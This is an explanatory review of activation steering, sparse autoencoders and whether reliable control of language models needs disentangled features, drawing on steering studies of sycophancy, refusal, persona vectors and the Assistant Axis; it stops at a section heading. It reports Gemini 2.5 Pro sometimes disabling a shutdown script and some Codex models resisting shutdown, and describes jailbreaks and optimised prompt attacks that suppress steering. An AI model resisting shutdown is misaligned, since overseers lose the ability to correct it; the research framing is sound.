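# Does reliable control of a language model require disentangled features?

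## How models are steered and what disentanglement means

Activation steering is a way of controlling a language model while it runs. Before producing each word, a model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, and steering changes some of those numbers directly. This takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model, and the prompt can stay the same. Researchers have used it to make models more concise, more truthful or less inclined to refuse. Its main problem is that a change meant for one behaviour often changes others too.

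Sycophancy, for example, is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tried to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, away from it. Buchan tested the model on both sides of each topic. In one conversation the user thinks cats are better than dogs, in another that dogs are better than cats, and each time the user asks for a yes or a no. On seven of 25 topics the model mostly agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%, so its answers could not have reflected a stable opinion. Buchan then subtracted the model's average internal state when it agreed from its average state when it disagreed, and added the difference while the model was answering. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%.

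The same vector also made the model less likely to agree with users who were right, such as those who think that the Earth is round or that astronauts landed on the Moon. Agreement with true statements fell by 20% in Buchan's breakdown by category, and by 14% in a second analysis that compared them with sycophantic items starting from a similar level of agreement. A test with only false statements would not have shown this effect, because the model rejected nearly all of them before steering, so its agreement could hardly fall further.

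Buchan found that the model represents flattering agreement and factual agreement in largely different regions of its internal space. The steering vector points about equally into both regions, so the intervention makes no use of the difference. One response is to separate the concepts first and build interventions from the separated parts. Another is to keep the mixed vector, provided that its effect on true statements is small and known in advance. Whether reliable control of a language model requires the separation depends on whether interventions on mixed directions can be selective and predictable enough without it. Buchan's experiment cannot settle this. Buchan calls it a case study, and it covers one behaviour and one steering method, with its main results coming from a single model.

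### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector at a token's position and information from earlier positions, then adds that output to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the network's input to its output, which the layers read from and write to. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. In Llama-3-8B, it has 4,096 numbers. Because every later layer reads the same stream, changing an activation in an early layer can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

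The individual numbers in an activation seldom mean anything on their own. The working assumption behind steering is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. If the unit vector u is the direction for "formal language", the dot product u·h measures how strongly the activation h expresses formality. Below, "feature" means whatever the model uses to represent a concept, which under this hypothesis is a direction.

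A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that has read much of the internet needs far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, summarise it, is that networks get around the limit with directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. The price is interference. Suppose that someone adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation. The reading for formality then becomes

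u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v)

If u and v are at right angles, the last term is zero and the formality reading does not change. If they overlap slightly, say with u·v = 0.1, a push of strength 8 moves the formality reading by 0.8, whatever the push was meant to change. This calculation covers only one layer. Whether the model's text becomes more formal depends on what the later, nonlinear layers do with the altered reading.

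Superposition is a popular but unproven explanation for the side effects of steering. In the benchmark paper *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) propose it as the simplest account that fits their measurements and label it a hypothesis. They write that establishing it would require isolating the overlapping components behind a particular side effect and showing that the steering direction loads onto them.

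### Steering with a vector

The basic operation is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v the steering vector, α the steering strength and h' the activation passed to the next layer. A negative α steers in the opposite direction.

The commonest recipe for v is the difference in means. One collects activations h⁺ from examples that show the behaviour and activations h⁻ from examples that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

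v = (1/n⁺) Σ h⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ h⁻

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of activations in the two sets. The formula explains much of what goes wrong. Anything that differs on average between the two sets ends up in v, wanted or not. If the polite examples are also longer, v contains some length. Buchan's examples differed in whether the model said yes or no, so the vector was bound to contain some general tendency to say no. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, treat such vectors as composites for this reason and try to take them apart.

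This kind of mixing comes from the data, whereas superposition would be a property of the model. Better-matched examples can therefore remove length from a politeness vector, but they can't put two directions at right angles if the model itself stores them at another angle.

Using the formula requires choosing the layer, the token positions and the strength. Buchan got the largest effects at layer 8 of 32 and almost none at layer 24. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give v unit length, scale it to the usual size of activations at the chosen layer and add it at every position in both the prompt and the answer. Other methods add it only after the user's instruction. Directional ablation, instead of adding v, removes the activation's component along it, so for a unit vector v, h' = h − (v·h)v. With additive steering, too much strength makes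 the text unusable. In Buchan's experiment, more than 88% of answers were still usable up to a strength of 2, but fewer than 68% were at a strength of 4.

All of these methods count as dense steering: the vector comes from labelled examples or from training, and nobody has decomposed the activations first.

### Steering with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate small network that tries to do the decomposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its encoder computes

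z = σ(Eh + b)

and its decoder computes

ĥ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training determines the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The function σ sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry zᵢ is the activation value of one latent, and dᵢ, a column of D, is its decoder direction, the direction that the latent writes. The encoder detects concepts and the decoder generates them. Jørgensen and Hansen give a reason for steering with the decoder. The weights that best detect a concept may also reflect other signals that help with detection, so they don't cleanly represent the concept itself.

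Training needs no labels. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, it minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

on average over many activations. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes the use of many latents at once, with λ setting the balance. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole, since the network could otherwise shrink every zᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, the largest with about 34 million latents. On a given token fewer than 300 were active on average.

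The reconstruction is never perfect. Theirs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to a third could be missing, and a model forced to run on ĥ would behave differently before anyone had steered it. The usual procedure avoids this by keeping the remainder. One computes the error e = h − ĥ, clamps latent j by replacing its value zⱼ with a chosen value a, decodes the edited list z', and adds the error back:

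h' = ĥ(z') + e

Since the decoder only adds up directions, everything except latent j cancels, and the formula reduces to

h' = h + (a − zⱼ)dⱼ

Clamping a latent is therefore the same as adding its decoder direction, with a strength that varies by token so that less is added where the latent is already active. Turning up a single latent can have a striking effect. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports that when its researchers turned up a latent that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge.

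Sparse steering means steering through one or a few latents. It differs from dense steering only in the direction dⱼ and the self-adjusting strength, so if it is more selective, the reason must be one or both of these. The quality of the direction depends on the dictionary. The problem of identifiability is whether training finds the model's own features or just one of many dictionaries that fit equally well. Trained dictionaries also show feature splitting, in which one concept spreads over several latents, and feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases where a more specific one fires instead.

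### Three meanings of "disentangled"

People who argue about whether control needs disentangled features often mean different things by "disentangled". Hiramatsu and colleagues say in a footnote that they use the word for semantically consistent, interpretable features, not in the strict sense of the research field that coined it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate the meanings most usefully in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, which uses sentences that vary in tense, voice, sentiment and subject matter.

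In a disentangled representation, each feature's activation predicts only one concept. For example, the activation of a sentiment feature predicts whether a sentence is positive but gives no information about its tense. Full disentanglement also requires each concept to have a single feature of its own. Researchers can check both properties by observing the model as it processes text, without changing anything in the model.

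A feature is selective if steering with it changes only the property it represents. For example, steering with a selective sentiment feature changes the sentiment but not the tense, voice or subject. To show that the feature is selective, one has to steer with it and measure all four properties.

Steering effects are additive if steering with two features at once changes each behaviour by the sum of the changes they cause separately. Mueller and colleagues call this disjointness. Additivity is different from selectivity, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose one vector raises positive sentiment by three points and formality by one, and a second raises formality by two. If both together raise formality by three, their effects add perfectly, but the sentiment vector still has a side effect on formality.

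The dispute is over whether selective steering requires a disentangled representation. The argument that it does seems simple, because pushing along a direction that carries two concepts moves both. But the later layers produce the behaviour, so steering with a mixed vector could still be selective if those layers hardly respond to its unwanted part, or if a second vector cancels that part.

Mueller and colleagues ask the converse question, whether a disentangled representation guarantees selectivity. Evidence on one question does not settle the other. If steering with disentangled features also changed other behaviours, those features might still be necessary for control, but they would be much less valuable. A vector that mixes several features but reliably changes one behaviour and no other would show that disentanglement is not necessary.

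### Four tests of reliable control

Comparing the positions requires a standard of control that does not assume whether features must be disentangled. An intervention gives reliable control if it has the intended effect, changes little else, is predictable and works on new inputs.

Most papers measure whether steering reaches the target. Siu and colleagues score this as the share of the remaining gap that steering closes, (s − y)/(1 − y), where y is the score before steering and s is the score after it. A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as one half. Steering can fall short even on this measure. When Buchan applied the same recipe to another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, sycophantic agreement fell only from 96% to 85%.

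Siu and colleagues measure selectivity by taking the root mean square of the changes on all the benchmarks that steering was not supposed to affect. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling. Shifts of +10, −10 and 0 points average to zero, but their root mean square is about 8. Any such score depends on which behaviours the evaluator chose to test. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish general abilities, such as fluent writing, from behaviours closely related to the target. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still write well and still refuse harmful requests. Checking the related behaviours is more informative, because an unselective vector is most likely to damage those.

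Predictability is a separate requirement. In Ong and colleagues' strict version, one should be able to predict, from only the unsteered model and the steering vector, which other behaviours will change most and whether each will increase or decrease. An operator who knows a side effect in advance can accept it, compensate for it or choose another vector. Buchan's vector is unselective but does fairly well on a looser version of this test. How readily the model agreed with both sides of a topic before steering predicted how far steering would move it, with a correlation of 0.84 on twelve topics not used to fit the prediction.

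The last test repeats the others on inputs unlike those used to build the intervention. Goyal and Daumé give the example of a harmful request disguised by a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. A much milder change mattered in Buchan's experiment. Buchan built the vector from prompts that cast the model as a friend in casual conversation. At a strength of 1, it lowered agreement with true statements by only 3% on those prompts, but from 100% to 70% when the same statements had neutral wording.

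## The case that control needs disentangled features

On this view, any mixed vector should produce a result like Buchan's, and choosing a better layer or strength can only limit the damage. The remedy is to find the separate features first and steer with those. Supporters also expect separate features to keep working on unfamiliar inputs, and argue that people can inspect and combine them in ways a mixed vector doesn't allow.

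### The dictionary-learning programme

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) wanted to understand models rather than steer them. Single neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its activity revealed little about what the model was doing. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and found the latents much easier to interpret than the neurons. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a commercial model the next year.

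Bricken and colleagues already expected control to be one benefit of a good decomposition. They wrote that it would let people watch for a particular feature and change the network's behaviour predictably by changing the values of a few features. They considered a decomposition good if people can say when each feature is active and what it does to later computation, if those two descriptions agree, and if the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. Steering depends most on the agreement between the two descriptions, because a latent that fires on flattery is a useful control only if turning it up produces flattery. Mueller and colleagues tested whether the two agree.

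Bricken and colleagues tried to train a model that never mixes its features. They even allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to several concepts. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts the right word there but splits its probability among three words in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours a neuron that fires in two situations. They concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully disentangled language model. The remaining option is to separate the features after training.

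### Why a mixed vector can move every concept

Causal representation learning gives the argument a mathematical form. Researchers in this field try to recover the variables that generated a set of data, so that they can change one and leave the others alone. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply its methods to steering. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, here in matrix form:

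h = Ag

Here g lists the strength of every concept in a text, and column aⱼ of the matrix A is the direction for concept j. If the concept strengths of two texts differ by Δg, their activations differ by AΔg, and everything the texts have in common cancels.

Suppose that an autoencoder learns to rebuild such differences perfectly, with one latent for each concept that varies. If the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent and the pairs cover all of them, Joshi and colleagues prove that the decoder must have the form A_V L. The matrix A_V contains the directions of the varying concepts, and L is an invertible matrix that mixes them. The differences alone cannot determine L, because the encoder can undo whatever mixing the decoder applies. The kth learned steering vector is therefore

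vₖ = L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + L₃ₖa₃ + …

and adding it to an activation changes concept 1 by L₁ₖ, concept 2 by L₂ₖ and so on. Unless all but one of these numbers happen to be zero, the vector moves several concepts, and it may move all of them.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly and still be a poor set of controls. If French and formality have directions a₁ and a₂, a dictionary containing v₁ = a₁ + a₂ and v₂ = a₁ − a₂ can reconstruct any shift in the two concepts without error. For example, a shift of 3 in French and 1 in formality equals 2v₁ + v₂. But steering with v₁ to get French also adds formality.

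The derivation has two gaps. It shows that nothing in this kind of training keeps the unwanted entries of L small, which is weaker than showing that they are large. It also covers only the concepts in an activation, not the text the model then writes. Joshi and colleagues work mostly with activations from after the last layer, where almost no computation remains that could discard the unwanted part. At earlier layers, the remaining computation could still discard it.

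If we have labeled pairs of texts for each concept that differ only in that concept, we can work out L and invert it. Under the linear assumption, a difference-in-means vector from such pairs would already be free of other concepts. The argument therefore applies more to the data usually used for dense steering than to dense steering itself. Natural texts rarely differ in only one respect, and writing pairs that do takes a lot of work.

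### Separating concepts by training on differences

Joshi and colleagues' method, the Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE), needs only pairs in which several unknown concepts change while others stay the same. One of their examples pairs a pretty pink round matte frame with an ugly grey round metallic one. The adjective, colour and texture change, but the shape and the object do not. The network learns to reconstruct the difference between the two activations, with a limit on how many latents it uses on average. They prove that, under this limit, L can only reorder and rescale the concepts, so each learned vector changes exactly one concept.

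The French example shows how the limit helps. If the only difference within a pair is a change of 2 in French, the true directions describe it with one latent, as 2a₁, while the mixed dictionary needs two, as v₁ + v₂. Over many pairs, the mixed dictionary exceeds the limit on latents.

This works only if the data include, for any two concepts, pairs that change each one without changing the other. If French and formality always changed together, the mixed dictionary would need no more latents than the true one. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Otherwise many pairs might change both concepts by exactly the same amount, and v₁ alone would describe a change that needs two of the true directions.

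Because the directions must be linearly independent, no more concepts can vary than the activation has dimensions. The method gets around superposition because this limit applies only to the concepts that vary within the pairs, not to everything the model stores. Joshi and colleagues suggest that in practice one can pair any two prompts in a dataset, but in a broad dataset nearly anything can vary between two prompts, so the condition could easily fail. The theorem also assumes that researchers know how many concepts vary and how many change in an average pair. Nobody knows this for ordinary text, so in the language-model experiments Joshi and colleagues used as many latents as the activation has dimensions.

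They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and on the even smaller Pythia-70M. To compute their main score, they match latents to labelled concepts and average the correlations. A score of 1 means the latents recover the concepts perfectly, apart from order and scale. The table shows the Gemma results. Gemma Scope is a published collection of ordinary SAEs, and the probe is a linear classifier trained with the labels.

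| Data | SSAE | Gemma Scope | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Single words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE's advantage is largest on correlated concepts, where ordinary methods should struggle according to the theory. The advantage almost disappears on refusal. The probe does far better than the SSAE on both sycophancy and refusal, so anyone who already has labels for those behaviours has little reason to prefer the SSAE.

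The evidence that separation improves steering is weaker. Joshi and colleagues mostly measure steering by the cosine similarity between a learned vector and the difference between two activations that differ in one concept. Methods with higher recovery scores generally did better on this measure. But when they gave the SSAE more latents than there were varying concepts, steering accuracy rose while the recovery score dropped substantially. If accurate steering required good recovery, steering accuracy should have fallen too. When they steered Gemma towards female pronouns in text following openings such as a start-up CEO's announcement, the SSAE vector needed less strength than Gemma Scope's. Pronoun counts can show that a vector has its intended effect, but not whether it changes anything else.

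### Transfer to new situations

A mixed vector can seem to represent a single concept when it is tested on the kind of data that produced it. If the French examples behind a translation vector are more formal than the English ones, the vector will also encode some formality. That seems correct on test examples from the same source, where the French is also more formal, but it causes errors on texts where the French isn't. The link between French and formality is specific to the dataset, while the model's direction for French should be the same wherever it uses French. Joshi and colleagues therefore predict that vectors for a single concept will work in new domains, and that mixed ones may work on familiar data but fail elsewhere.

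The SSAE's English-to-French vectors, learned from words for occupations, transferred well to words for household objects, while those from ordinary SAEs did no better than simple baselines. The result fits the prediction, but the test covered only one concept and single words, with transfer measured by cosine similarity. Switching word lists is also a much smaller change than going from an ordinary request to a jailbreak.

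### Inspection and combination

The argument from inspection goes back to Bricken and colleagues. The space of possible activations grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they saw no way to understand or search it unless it breaks down into independent parts that people can understand separately. For example, twenty independent on-off features have about a million joint states, but an auditor who knows they are independent only has to check twenty features. A difference-in-means vector isn't broken down this way, so an auditor can read the examples used to compute it and observe its effects, but cannot tell which other concepts it contains.

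Named features would let auditors search directly for problematic ones. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code. For several simpler latents, they had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about 1,000 activations of each matched the latent's description. The strongest activations matched well, but weaker ones matched less closely. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, also responded weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. A latent's name is therefore most trustworthy when the latent is strongly active.

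Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the presence of such latents, since a model can represent lying without lying. Inspecting every latent would also be an enormous job. In their largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, but that still leaves nearly 12 million to inspect. A full list would help only if it described the model's real parts, which is the problem of identifiability. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

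A useful system needs several controls at once. Someone might want answers that are polite, brief and in French. If each control has a separate direction that moves only one concept, the operator can set it without thinking about the others. With mixed vectors, turning up politeness may lengthen the answer, and shortening it may make it less polite. In the linear model, an operator who knew L could still calculate the right settings, but one who didn't would have to test every combination, and ten controls already form 45 pairs. Even separate directions guarantee independence only in the activation, because later layers could still make the features interact.

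### Splitting an existing steering vector

Hiramatsu and colleagues apply these ideas to vectors that people already use. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, adapts the SSAE's training on differences to find which concepts make up a given difference-in-means vector. They built a vector for medical text by contrasting biomedical questions and answers from PubMedQA with general instructions. They built another for unsafe text by contrasting the most harmful answers in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with the harmless ones. They used 8,192 prompts with answers from each set, and layers halfway and three-quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

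The method first matches each token's activation in the positive set with the most similar activation in the negative set and subtracts the two. Similar activations tend to come from the same token, so the difference should mostly reflect context. A small SAE then learns to reconstruct these differences from 16 directions, using four at a time on average. To name a direction, the researchers steer the model with it on ten instructions and have GPT-5.4 describe how the answers changed. A smaller GPT model then checks the description on 128 more instructions, and a panel of model judges discards directions that are duplicates or unrelated to the dataset.

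Between two and seven directions remained for each combination of dataset, model and layer. At the later Qwen layer, the medical vector split into directions for cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, discussion of research studies, and diseases and their complications. The trained SAEs reconstructed the difference-in-means vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, so the 16 directions cover most of what the vectors contain.

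A judge named the most prominent concept that steering added to each of 128 answers, and the purity score measures how similar those concepts were to one another. For medical text, the original vectors scored between 0.14 and 0.21, and the parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. For unsafe text, the parts averaged higher than the original vector in three of four cases. In the fourth, the original vector scored 0.50 and the parts averaged 0.44, because the original mostly brought up a single topic, cyberattacks.

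Some of the improvement comes from the filtering. Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the 16 learned directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and filtered them in the same way. At least one random difference survived in seven cases, and in five of those the survivors beat the original vector. The SAE still helped, since 36 of its directions survived in total, compared with 13 random differences, and its directions scored higher in six of those seven cases.

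The score can miss side effects because the judge names only the most prominent concept. A direction that always adds cell biology and also always makes answers longer would count as pure. The score measures whether a direction has the same effect on every prompt, but selectivity also requires that the direction have no other effects.

The researchers also used the parts to edit a vector. The unsafe vector contained components that worked against its main effect, which no one could have seen from the averaged vector alone. Removing one of these components clearly changed behaviour at the earlier layer in both models but had little effect at the later one. This is some of the best evidence for inspection, because the names of the parts led to a prediction about behaviour that held at one of the two layers.

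The results from Hiramatsu and colleagues don't show that the parts they found are the model's own features. They disclaim disentanglement in the strict sense and say that their decomposition is not unique. A different random seed gave similar but not identical parts. In one setting, raising the number of latents from 16 to 128 raised the number of surviving parts from seven to 33, with finer distinctions among them. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, scored about as well on purity but produced parts with different meanings. An auditor would therefore get a different list of parts from each method, and the purity scores would give little reason to prefer one list over the other.

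### Building control in during training

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that control should start during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. In an ordinary model, instructions and other text arrive through the same channel, so whoever writes the text can influence how the model interprets its task. Their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has a second channel. One network reads a list of control features and passes the result through this channel to the network that writes the text, which can read from the channel but not write to it.

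They took the control features from an SAE for another model, Gemma-3-4B. For each stretch of training text, they recorded which latents were active. They gave Mancelle-3B some of these as a description of the words to come, and some inactive latents as features to avoid. They also shuffled the continuations at 15% of the boundaries between stretches, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what followed and the control channel more useful.

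A judge scored how clearly each of 100 test concepts appeared in the answers, on a scale from 0 to 2. Mancelle-3B scored 1.31 and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered with a prompt, scored 1.19, a difference within the noise. Qwen's text was more fluent, at 1.57 against 0.97 for Mancelle-3B. Difference-in-means steering on a fine-tuned Pythia model of similar size scored 1.11 for concepts, but only at a strength that made the text nearly unreadable.

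The difference was bigger under attack. Castillo and colleagues used an optimiser to search for a prompt ending that would suppress the steered concept. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, while the prompted Qwen model kept 26%. In a harsher test, where the attacker could optimise the input vectors directly instead of choosing words, Mancelle-3B kept 81%. Attacks that changed internal activations weakened Mancelle-3B's steering about as much as they weakened the other methods. At 400 million parameters, a model with the control channel also steered better and resisted input attacks better than an ordinary model trained on the same data.

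However, Mancelle-3B's controls are blends of many features rather than separate ones. Castillo and colleagues kept 16,261 of the SAE's 65,536 latents, grouped those with similar descriptions and selected 844 groups. A typical group contains five latents and the largest contains 176. Latents with similar descriptions may not have the same effect. To steer towards a concept, they compute a difference in means over the activity of these 844 named groups instead of over raw activations. The 1.31 therefore measures how well a blend of groups works, not whether one group controls one concept.

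An auditor can read which groups a blend turns up or down, but the groups' names are a poor guide, because two almost unrelated lists of groups can bring out the same concept. Castillo and colleagues computed some blends from examples and built others by choosing groups whose descriptions resembled the target concept. The two kinds of blend had a cosine similarity of only 0.03, yet the ones chosen by description still reached a concept score of 1.10.

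Mancelle-3B's robustness does not seem to come from its features either. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned another Pythia model to follow labels in its prompt that referred to the same control groups. This model kept 73% of its concept score against prompt endings found by search, but no more than 42% when the attacker optimised the input vectors. Since both models used the same groups, Mancelle-3B's advantage more likely comes from its protected channel and its pretraining than from how well its features are separated.

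## The case that entangled interventions are good enough

Mancelle-3B's controls work even though they mix concepts. People who doubt that control needs disentangled features consider this normal. They think an intervention is good enough if it produces the wanted behaviour and careful testing finds no serious side effects, whatever mixture of concepts it changes inside the model. Most control of language models already works this way.

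### Prompting and fine-tuning

People can control a model by asking for a short, polite answer, without knowing how it represents brevity or politeness. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights on examples of the wanted behaviour, doesn't require that knowledge either. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of SAEs and difference-in-means vectors.

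Prompts also give finer control. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests targets at three levels of detail, such as enthusiasm, then celebratory emphasis, then the word "hooray". A model judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the researchers combined the three scores. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, difference-in-means vectors scored between 2.9 and 3.1 on the broadest targets, about as well as a plain prompt. On the narrowest targets they scored 0.14 or less, while the prompt scored about 3 or more. This is probably because a fixed push at every token can change the mood of a text but can't make the model use a particular word once.

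A prompt can even fix a behaviour that looks dangerous. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems on a computer, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, although the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to state that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with this wording.

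These cases show that engineers can control a model without finding its features, but the model may still need separate ones. It has learned from a huge amount of text that a request for brevity differs from a request for politeness. A prompt may be selective because the model handles the two requests through separate features, whereas a steering vector changes the activation directly and bypasses that processing. If so, prompting depends on features that the model has already disentangled.

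Researchers could test this explanation by measuring how much the model's directions overlap for many pairs of concepts, then prompting for one concept in each pair and recording any change in the other. If prompts rely on separate features, they should have larger side effects on pairs that overlap more. Another experiment could record the average change a prompt makes to one layer's activations, then add that change as a fixed vector without the prompt. If the vector were as selective as the prompt, dense steering would only need better vectors. If it had more side effects, the prompt's selectivity would have to come from something a fixed vector can't copy, such as adjustments that vary from token to token. The two benchmarks can't settle the question because they score only the target concept and the quality of the answer, not other behaviours.

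Fine-tuning isn't always selective either. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers exaggerated the differences between that model and an earlier one to see what training had changed. The exaggerated model was blunter, and sometimes answered a user's factual mistake by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks that training against sycophancy probably caused this, which would make it similar to the side effect that Buchan found with a steering vector. Other text can also override prompts. For example, Castillo and colleagues' attack removed about three-quarters of a prompted model's concept score. Prompting and fine-tuning are therefore good evidence that useful control doesn't require engineers to identify features, but weaker evidence that such control is reliable.

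### The refusal direction and persona vectors

The best-known success of dense steering is the refusal direction. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they used directional ablation to remove this direction from the model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing. Google DeepMind cites the work as an example of a claim about a model's internals that yields a checkable prediction about its behaviour. Later studies found that refusal involves several directions, so the intervention had worked even though the original account of the model was incomplete. However, switching off refusal altogether is much easier than stopping a model from refusing harmless requests while it still refuses harmful ones.

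Chen and colleagues extended the recipe to character traits in 2025 with persona vectors. The procedure needs only a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model uses the description to write instructions that call for the trait, instructions that call for its opposite, and questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, and a judge checks which answers show the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two uses for it. Developers can monitor a trait by measuring how far activations point along the vector, and suppress it by steering with a negative strength, for example when fine-tuning has accidentally changed a model's character.

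Chen and colleagues also use the vectors to prevent such accidents, by adding, rather than subtracting, the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples push activations towards a reading of 3 along the trait's direction. Training would normally change the weights until they produced that reading. If the developers add the 3, the weights no longer need to change to produce it. The developers stop adding the vector after training, and the trait should return to about its old level.

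Suppose the vector is mixed, with v = a₁ + 0.3a₂, where a₁ is the direction for sycophancy and a₂ the direction for formality. Adding 3v supplies the 3 units of sycophancy, but also 0.9 units of formality that the training examples don't require. Training may then adjust the weights to subtract 0.9 units of formality, which would leave the model less formal than before once the vector is removed. Real training may not compensate so exactly, and the difference may not affect later layers. But any side effect would be in the weights, so turning off the steering would not undo it. Developers who use mixed vectors this way therefore need to test the finished model for changes beyond the target trait.

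Google DeepMind describes a project in which Casademunt and Juang instead removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. They wanted to stop the model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. Their method removes whole subspaces, which can contain several directions. It could also prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly in unrelated situations.

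### The Assistant Axis

Developers sometimes want to control a mixture of traits. Chat models normally act as a helpful assistant, but they can slip into other characters, some of them harmful. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved away from the assistant character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used a method similar to the one for persona vectors. Each model played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, while answering 240 questions, and the researchers averaged its activations for each character. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation as its usual self minus the average over the characters. It combines many traits, with transparent, grounded and flexible at the assistant end and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic at the other.

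The researchers used the axis against jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Without steering, these succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant end made harmful answers much rarer, and the models mostly still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. To limit the side effects of constant steering, Lu and colleagues then developed activation capping:

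h' = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis at unit length and τ is a minimum reading. If τ is 5, the formula adds 2v to an activation with a reading of 3 and leaves one with a reading of 7 unchanged. The method had useful effects only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once, eight in Qwen and sixteen in Llama.

In these two models, capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is one of the strongest results for entangled interventions because it combines a large safety effect with a check of general abilities. Capping is selective partly because it leaves most activations unchanged, which limits the damage that even a vector mixing several features can do.

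The result has limits. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing settings on these same tests, so performance on new prompts could be somewhat worse. They set the threshold near the ordinary assistant's average reading, so capping also changes ordinary answers that fall below it. The four ability tests don't cover harmless role-play, which seems to be the behaviour most at risk. Requests to write in a particular voice also moved the models away from the Assistant end, so capping could make them worse at fiction.

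The axis doesn't separate good characters from bad ones. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave harmful answers more often after playing the demon. A cap on the axis pulls both roles back toward the Assistant. That may be fine for a developer who wants the model to always stay in its usual character, but a developer who wants to allow the angel and block the demon needs at least one more direction.

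### Google DeepMind's change of approach

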